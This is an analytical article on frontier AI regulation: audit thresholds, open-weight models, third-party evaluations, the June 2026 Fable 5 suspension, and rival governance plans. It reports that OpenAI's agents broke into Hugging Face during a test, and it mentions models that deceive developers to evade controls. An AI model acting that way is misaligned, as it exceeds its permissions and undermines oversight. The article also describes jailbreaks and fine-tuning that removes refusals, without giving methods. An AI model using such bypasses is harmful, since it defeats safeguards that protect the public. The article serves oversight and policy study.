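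| EU Code of Practice | More than 10<sup>25</sup> (presumed systemic risk) | None | Outside evaluation of the model, with two exceptions |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | More than 10<sup>26</sup> | More than $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending over 36 months | Annual compliance audit |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | More than 10<sup>26</sup> | More than $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending over 36 months | Annual compliance audit, plus IVO reports at least every six months |

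Tech Times named OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as companies that would have faced audits under the June draft. The same four are the most likely to face the Illinois audit. Affiliates' revenue counts, so a small laboratory inside a large company easily meets the revenue threshold. Whether Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are covered depends on how much computing power they used for their own models. Companies rarely publish that figure, so outsiders can't easily check which ones should be complying.

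The Illinois revenue test does not cover a start-up that has raised billions from investors but has few customers. The FRONTIER Act would cover some of these companies because its test also includes spending. A company with $120 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over three years would need an audit under the bill but not in Illinois. A company that sold nothing would not need either audit, however capable its models were.

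Computing power is also an imperfect guide to danger. DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 competed with the leading models of its time, yet training it took an estimated 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about a thirtieth of the American threshold and a third of the European one. The estimate follows a common rule of thumb and is six times the product of two figures DeepSeek reported, the 37 billion parameters V3 uses for each token and its 14.8 trillion training tokens. As training methods improve, developers will be able to build more dangerous models below any fixed threshold.

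The U.S. House of Representatives bill requires the Under Secretary to review the thresholds at least every two years and take such improvements into account, but it allows the Under Secretary only to raise the thresholds. Raising them would help if ordinary models began to exceed 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but Congress would have to pass another law to cover smaller models if they became dangerous.

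### Do audits entrench large companies?

OpenAI and Anthropic both backed Illinois's SB 315, which passed the House unanimously and faced only five opposing votes in the Senate, according to the Daily Herald. Critics of AI regulation often argue that large companies welcome it because small rivals can't afford to comply, and the support for SB 315 could be evidence of this. Anthropic, however, argued in 2024 that building up testing capacity outside the companies would reduce regulatory capture.

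The cost of an audit is a weak reason to expect the rules to entrench large companies. A $1 million audit would take 0.2 per cent of the revenue of a company just above the Illinois threshold, and training the model costs far more. One Nvidia H100 chip doing 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second would need about 69 million hours to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which would cost roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. Newer chips are cheaper to use, but a company that can pay for such a model can also pay for an audit. Most start-ups never reach the thresholds.

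The shortage of auditors is a better reason for concern. A newly qualifying company has 90 days to hire an auditor, and by then its larger rivals may have booked most of the competent firms. Illinois also makes large developers share the cost of running the law "pro rata", without specifying whether this means equal shares or shares based on revenue. Equal shares would be hardest on the smallest company. The state could solve both problems cheaply by giving newcomers more time when no auditor is available and charging fees in proportion to revenue.

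Large companies may also capture a law by making it lenient. Illinois lets each developer write its own thresholds and choose its own auditor, so companies can support the law without giving up much control. Competitors could still enter the market under this kind of capture, and companies of any size could claim that outsiders had checked them when the check was undemanding.

Anthropic's argument is strongest here, because officials who can't examine a model have to take the developer's word for how dangerous it is and which rules are practical. UK AISI, by contrast, examined GPT-5.5 itself and found a universal jailbreak. But the argument depends on who controls the testing capacity. If developers choose and pay the auditors, and officials see only redacted reports, audits do little to make the government less dependent on developers.

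The FRONTIER Act is better than the Illinois law on this point because officials would receive IVO reports directly, could see the unredacted evidence, and could order another assessment. They would still need enough expertise to recognise a poor report, and the bill gives them only 180 days from enactment to write the rules for licensing and overseeing assessors. Anthropic's claim is therefore plausible for public testers and for private testers that officials can check, but an audit requirement alone won't produce that benefit.

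### Models that anyone can download

An open-weight model has weights that its developer publishes, so anyone with suitable computers can run it. If a tester finds a problem in a closed model, the developer can add a filter, ban an account or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, the developer can only publish a better version and ask people to use it, because copies already downloaded will keep working.

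Safeguards are also much weaker. Filters and account checks run on the developer's servers, so a user who runs the model elsewhere can leave them out. The model may still refuse dangerous requests, but fine-tuning can often remove those refusals. A high refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe, and a useful test before release has to measure what the model can do after an attacker has retrained it, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss.

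Existing laws don't fit open-weight models well. Illinois law treats publishing a model's weights as deploying it, and the U.S. House of Representatives bill gives releasing weights as an example of a change that can require a new risk assessment. But both let the developer publish its report at the same time as the model. A reader who spots a mistake that day might still get it fixed if the model is closed, but not if its weights have been released. The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but the order would bind only the developer and people knowingly acting with it, not others who had downloaded the weights independently.

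Many leading open-weight developers are Chinese. Illinois might claim jurisdiction over a foreign company whose model people use in the state, but it would struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no American assets. If strict rules applied in practice only to American developers, users might switch to foreign models that had faced less testing. This risk gives governments a reason to test foreign open-weight models themselves, which they can do without the developer's permission.

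Open weights make independent research easier and give customers an alternative to a few large companies. A rule that in effect banned open models could therefore entrench those companies more than any audit fee would.

The state laws and the federal bill exclude risks from information that people can find in similar form elsewhere, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model". A developer using the common defence of open release, that the information is already available, can therefore cite a textbook but not a rival's model. This prevents developers from each justifying a release by pointing to the previous one, but it also means that a model could count as dangerous for providing information that a freely downloadable model already provides.

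A reasonable rule would require an outside test that includes fine-tuning before a developer releases the weights of a model near the frontier, and a waiting period long enough for someone to act on the result. For models well behind the frontier, a quick screen would usually be enough. The hard cases are models that seem safe when released but become dangerous later, as people find better ways to use them. Testing can't rule this out, so a government that allows the release of powerful open-weight models also has to prepare for it.

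## What happens when a test finds a problem?

The developer usually decides what to do about the problem. American state laws on frontier AI penalise companies for breaking their own rules or misleading the public, but none requires them to fix a weakness found by an outsider. What happens next therefore depends mostly on how seriously the developer takes the result and who else hears about it.

### From a private note to a government order

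The mildest consequence is a private note to the developer. This gives the developer time to fix a weakness before attackers learn of it, and a false alarm does little harm. But the developer can easily ignore a note that nobody else has seen. Publishing the finding puts more pressure on the developer, because customers and journalists can ask what it did about the problem. Testers can avoid helping attackers by reporting that they got past a safeguard without explaining how.

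Either step can lead to a fix. METR spent three weeks attacking an Anthropic monitoring system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which have since been repaired, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). British and American government testers have also found problems that developers fixed before release. Sometimes a company responds to a finding by changing its tests instead of its model, as OpenAI did when it adopted some of its outside reviewers' recommendations for gpt-oss.

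A developer can also restrict a release to selected customers. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its first Mythos model to 12 American technology and financial firms so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not planned to restrict GPT-5.6 but did so in late June at the White House's request. A restricted release preserves some of a model's benefits, but whoever chooses the customers can favour some companies over their competitors.

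A restricted release delays access for everyone not included in it. A company may also postpone the whole release until it has dealt with a tester's concerns. Outsiders will rarely know about the postponement unless the company had already announced a release date.

The most forceful consequence of finding a problem is a government order. The US government first used one to limit a frontier model in June 2026, over a weakness that the finder had initially reported privately to the developer.

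### How often companies respond in public

In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues tried to measure how often third-party findings lead to action. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

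The researchers classified 211 of the findings as adverse, meaning that they were empirical, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and pointed to something that could be a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of the 211 adverse findings, 179 also met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance. For 154 of those (86 per cent), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

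A company counts as having responded only if it made a specific change, such as altering the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. The change must be proportionate to the risk, and the company must have publicly documented it and explicitly attributed it to the finding. A company that repaired a filter without disclosing it would therefore not count as having responded, nor would one that announced "improved safeguards" without mentioning the tester whose work had prompted them.

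Companies have some good reasons not to announce repairs. An announcement can draw attackers to similar weaknesses, and a confidentiality agreement may cover the original finding. So more than the remaining 14 per cent of findings probably led to a change. If companies had fixed half of the 154 without announcing it, for example, they would have acted on 102 of the 179, or 57 per cent. Outsiders can't tell whether the true figure is close to that. Companies had also had little time to respond to findings from the last few months of the period.

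The count of 25 responses that met the definition could also be too high, because a company's announcement doesn't prove that its fix works.

Governments did only slightly more than companies. The Belfer Center researchers found evidence that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19 per cent) in some form, but only one case involved binding action. This is less surprising than the companies' silence, since many weaknesses need a technical fix rather than a new rule.

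The researchers conclude that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond to outside findings in ways that others can attribute and verify. The data support this claim about the public record well, but they do not show that companies ignore 86 per cent of serious warnings.

Casper and colleagues also compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. The easiest first step would be a duty to reply in public. A company could still reply that a finding needs no action, but others could judge its reasons. The FRONTIER Act's 14-day deadline for answering an assessor's recommendations comes close to such a duty, although the reply would go to officials.

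### The order that took Fable 5 offline

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the launch several times and officials had not objected.

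Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way past some of the safeguards and told Anthropic. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and supplies it with computing power. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the weakness on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. At least five other companies contacted senior officials.

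On 12 June the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the weakness or withdraw the models. Anthropic did not withdraw them. At 5.21 p.m. it received a Commerce Department letter barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model without government approval. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

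The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the weakness was and how the company had handled it. Officials considered it a threat to national security. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said the government had acted "reluctantly" after Anthropic's chief executive refused to fix the weakness or pull the model, according to Tom's Hardware. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", Fox Business reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

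Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and gave users nothing they couldn't get from rival models. It warned that withdrawing models for such reasons across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to what the report contained.

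Later tests supported Anthropic on the severity of this finding. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but others can check the claim about public models.

Anthropic was mainly arguing about what the technique had exposed, but the government may have been worried about whether it could trust Fable 5's safeguards at all. Anthropic itself considered the underlying model too dangerous to release without them, so a small gap could be alarming even if nothing dangerous had yet come through it. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos.

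### What standard did the government apply?

The government published no standard. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks the government probably relied on export control regulations, which treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. These regulations let the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement immediately by letter. He considers the legal authority plausible but doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of American technology, which suggests many members thought existing law did not cover it. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

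The order may have been lawful, but export rules control who may receive a technology and don't define how strong a model's safeguards must be. According to Lau and colleagues, officials first said they would allow a new release only if Anthropic guaranteed that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of its frontier models. Security experts doubted that any company could meet that condition.

The government eventually accepted much less. On 26 June it let about 100 approved companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, nearly three weeks after Anthropic had switched it off. Bove (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. That standard would be hard for another company to apply.

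Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The new filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI believed that about the old safeguards, its view is hard to reconcile with an emergency order.

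The settlement also depended on Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, tell the government about malicious use of the two models, and work with officials on how it releases current and future models. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

Anthropic publicly described a specific safeguard and named the report that had prompted it, which are the features the Belfer researchers looked for. But their sample consisted of published reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, so it probably would not have included this case.

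After the dispute, Anthropic began to draft a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposed scale has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort an attacker needs to turn it into an attack
- how easily others could find or obtain it

By Anthropic's account, the June weakness would score low on at least the first of these. The scale would have given both sides something more definite to argue about, but it still needs a rule for combining the four scores and a level at which a company or government must act. Developers shouldn't set that level alone, because withdrawing a model costs them money.

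### Anthropic's proposal for a power to block

Two days before the order, Anthropic had called for a law that would let the government block dangerous models. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) proposes to cover developers whose models need more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computing threshold matches the EU's, and the spending test would cover some start-ups that the Illinois law does not.

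These developers would have to test their models in the same four areas Amodei's June essay lists, from biological weapons to automated AI research, and publish a summary of the results. They would also have to publish a risk report at least every six months, and a system card whenever they released a model that was materially more capable or had materially weaker safeguards. They would have to report critical safety incidents to the government within 15 days.

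Within six months of the law passing, each developer would have to start working regularly with at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would get unredacted reports and access to the company's most capable models, and could question the company. It would then publish a review, including any disagreement with the company's estimate of the risk.

Anthropic is less definite about the power to block. It says there should ultimately be a way to "block or deter" the release of models that pose significant catastrophic risks, and offers several options that legislators could combine. In one, a government agency could act if:

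- the company had not completed or published the required reports and evaluations
- the evaluator was not independent or qualified enough
- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the company's own assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards

The agency could seek fines or stop the company from releasing more models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict a model that people were already using.

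Anthropic also lists possible safeguards against abuse by the agency. The agency might have to ask a court to impose any penalty or ban. Emergency measures would be temporary and would lapse unless the court upheld them. The law might forbid the agency from acting on its own view of the risk. It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard, whoever made them. Companies could challenge a decision through a fast court review.

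The provision on time and access partly answers the objection that evaluation regimes leave it to the public to prove that a model is dangerous. If an evaluator needed two months with a model but got only ten days, the agency could act without first showing that the model was dangerous. But Anthropic doesn't say how much time is enough, or how likely a catastrophe must be to count as a significant risk.

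Forbidding the agency to rely on its own assessment would prevent some abuses, but it might also stop the agency from acting on a real danger. If government scientists found a serious biological risk that the company's evaluator had missed, the agency would have to wait until the evaluator or the company agreed. Anthropic suggests that a government body could eventually do the evaluator's job, which would remove this problem but also most of the protection against abuse. It would be better to let the agency act on its own tests if it has to show the evidence to a court quickly, in secret where necessary.

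Under that option, Amazon's report alone could not have justified the June order. Officials would have needed an evaluation that found a significant catastrophic risk, or a failure in the evaluation itself.

### OpenAI's proposal for a test without a veto

OpenAI published a rival plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, on 2 June 2026. Khan (2026) reproduces the plan and criticises it clause by clause in a paper of the same name for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Under OpenAI's plan, once CAISI had enough expertise and staff, the most capable models would have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

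| | Anthropic's framework | OpenAI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Outside check of the model | Independent evaluator, engaged regularly | CAISI before public release, plus periodic assessments by certified private bodies |
| Power to stop a release | Yes, in several possible forms | None |
| Too little time to test | Possible ground for government action | Developer may release once the deadline passes |
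| What becomes public | Company's reports and the evaluator's review | CAISI's findings and the developer's response |
| Models used only inside the company | In the six-monthly risk report if substantially riskier | Periodic assessments of highly capable ones |

Khan argues that a mandatory test without a veto resembles a well-funded team of government testers with a duty to disclose. The developer would still face bad publicity if it ignored a warning, and perhaps liability if the model later caused severe harm. She thinks this works for most of the plan but is weakest for catastrophes, because a lawsuit cannot undo a pandemic.

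Her strongest criticism is of the deadline. CAISI would be most likely to miss it when several companies released models at once, so the check would be weakest when CAISI had the most models to examine. She suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. An agency could still abuse repeated extensions, so a law would also need to limit how many are allowed.

Khan also thinks OpenAI has put the steps in the wrong order. The plan would override state laws on the same risks before anyone has agreed on how to measure loss of control or AI's ability to improve itself, and while few qualified assessors exist. If Congress cancelled the state laws first, there might be years when neither regime worked properly. CAISI would also develop some of its methods with the companies it tests, and the plan never defines "severe risk". Anthropic would let federal law override state laws only if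 the federal law matched or exceeded the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework.

OpenAI's plan addresses the gap that the Belfer researchers found. Companies would have to publicly explain how they responded to CAISI's findings, so a missing response would be visible. A government unwilling to give anyone a veto over releases could adopt this requirement alone and still learn much more than it does now. For biological weapons and loss of control, where a mistake may be irreversible, Anthropic's proposal is better because someone outside the company could stop the release.

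### Could a government abuse the power?

The June case gives opponents of a veto good reason to worry. Anthropic had already clashed with the administration by refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or to control autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic was challenging the label in court. Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls, and that officials reportedly had no plans to impose them on other models with similar abilities. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that the solution might be "an attitude fix" by Anthropic.

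Hostility probably doesn't explain everything. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had pushed for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a government-approved list of 111 with access to Mythos. The additions reportedly included a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. Later in June the White House also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, although its relations with OpenAI were much better.

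There is still a case for giving governments formal power over releases. The administration stopped Fable 5 without any law written for the purpose, and had no duty to publish its evidence or treat rival companies alike. A good law would make such an order harder to misuse. But Congress would also have to stop officials from using export controls to get around the new procedure. Otherwise the law would just give them another way to pressure a company.

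### How much delay is reasonable?

Blocking a model wrongly can also do harm. Legion LegalTech sued the government in June because the export controls had cut off its developers in Canada. Programmers who use a blocked model to find and fix security flaws lose access to it, while attackers may switch to another. Danny Jenkins, who runs the cybersecurity company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that such controls would leave the United States behind and not stop criminals.

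How long testing delays a release depends partly on staffing. Suppose five developers each release six models a year that need a government evaluation, and each evaluation takes one team four weeks. That would be 120 team-weeks of work a year, which three teams could do if the releases were evenly spaced. But releases are often close together, as when OpenAI and Anthropic both launched models on 22 September 2026. If four companies each launched a model in the same month, one model would have to wait or go untested.

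A fourth or fifth team would cost far less than holding back a frontier model. Khan estimates that a draft House bill implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its current budget, though she expects hiring experts to be harder than paying for computing. Any remaining delay seems justified for models that could help cause a catastrophe, but not for every minor update.

### Models that nobody outside can use

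A check at release does nothing about a dangerous model that a company uses only internally. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* points out that many experts expect the worst risks to arise during development. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

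Neither company's proposal closes this gap. OpenAI's would require a CAISI evaluation before public release, so a company could use a model internally for months without needing one. OpenAI's proposal also includes periodic assessments that would cover some internal models, but the private assessors carrying them out could not stop a company from using a model. Under Anthropic's framework, a company would have to describe substantially riskier internal models in its risk report, but up to six months could pass between reports.

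The rules on reporting incidents might also miss a case like the July break-in. OpenAI's version covers incidents "involving deployed models", which might not include a model under test. Anthropic's version covers loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers models that deceive their developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A break-in at another company might not meet any of these conditions. A simpler rule would require developers to report any unauthorised attack by their models on outside systems.

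The gap matters more as internal models get further ahead of public ones. In *Send Them In*, Leicht argues that governments can respond to AI step by step only if they have time between surprises. He points to a major mathematical result from an unreleased model far ahead of the public frontier. He wants third parties to oversee the companies from inside, where they could notice a dangerous model long before a release check. But someone would still need the authority to stop the company from using it.

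A law could require an outside check before a company's staff start using a much more capable model for ordinary work. Amodei has since proposed a risk assessment at that point and at the start of training. Internal use is a better trigger than public release, but the rule would be harder to enforce because outsiders can't see when internal use begins. Embedded evaluators or records of computing use could help show when it does.
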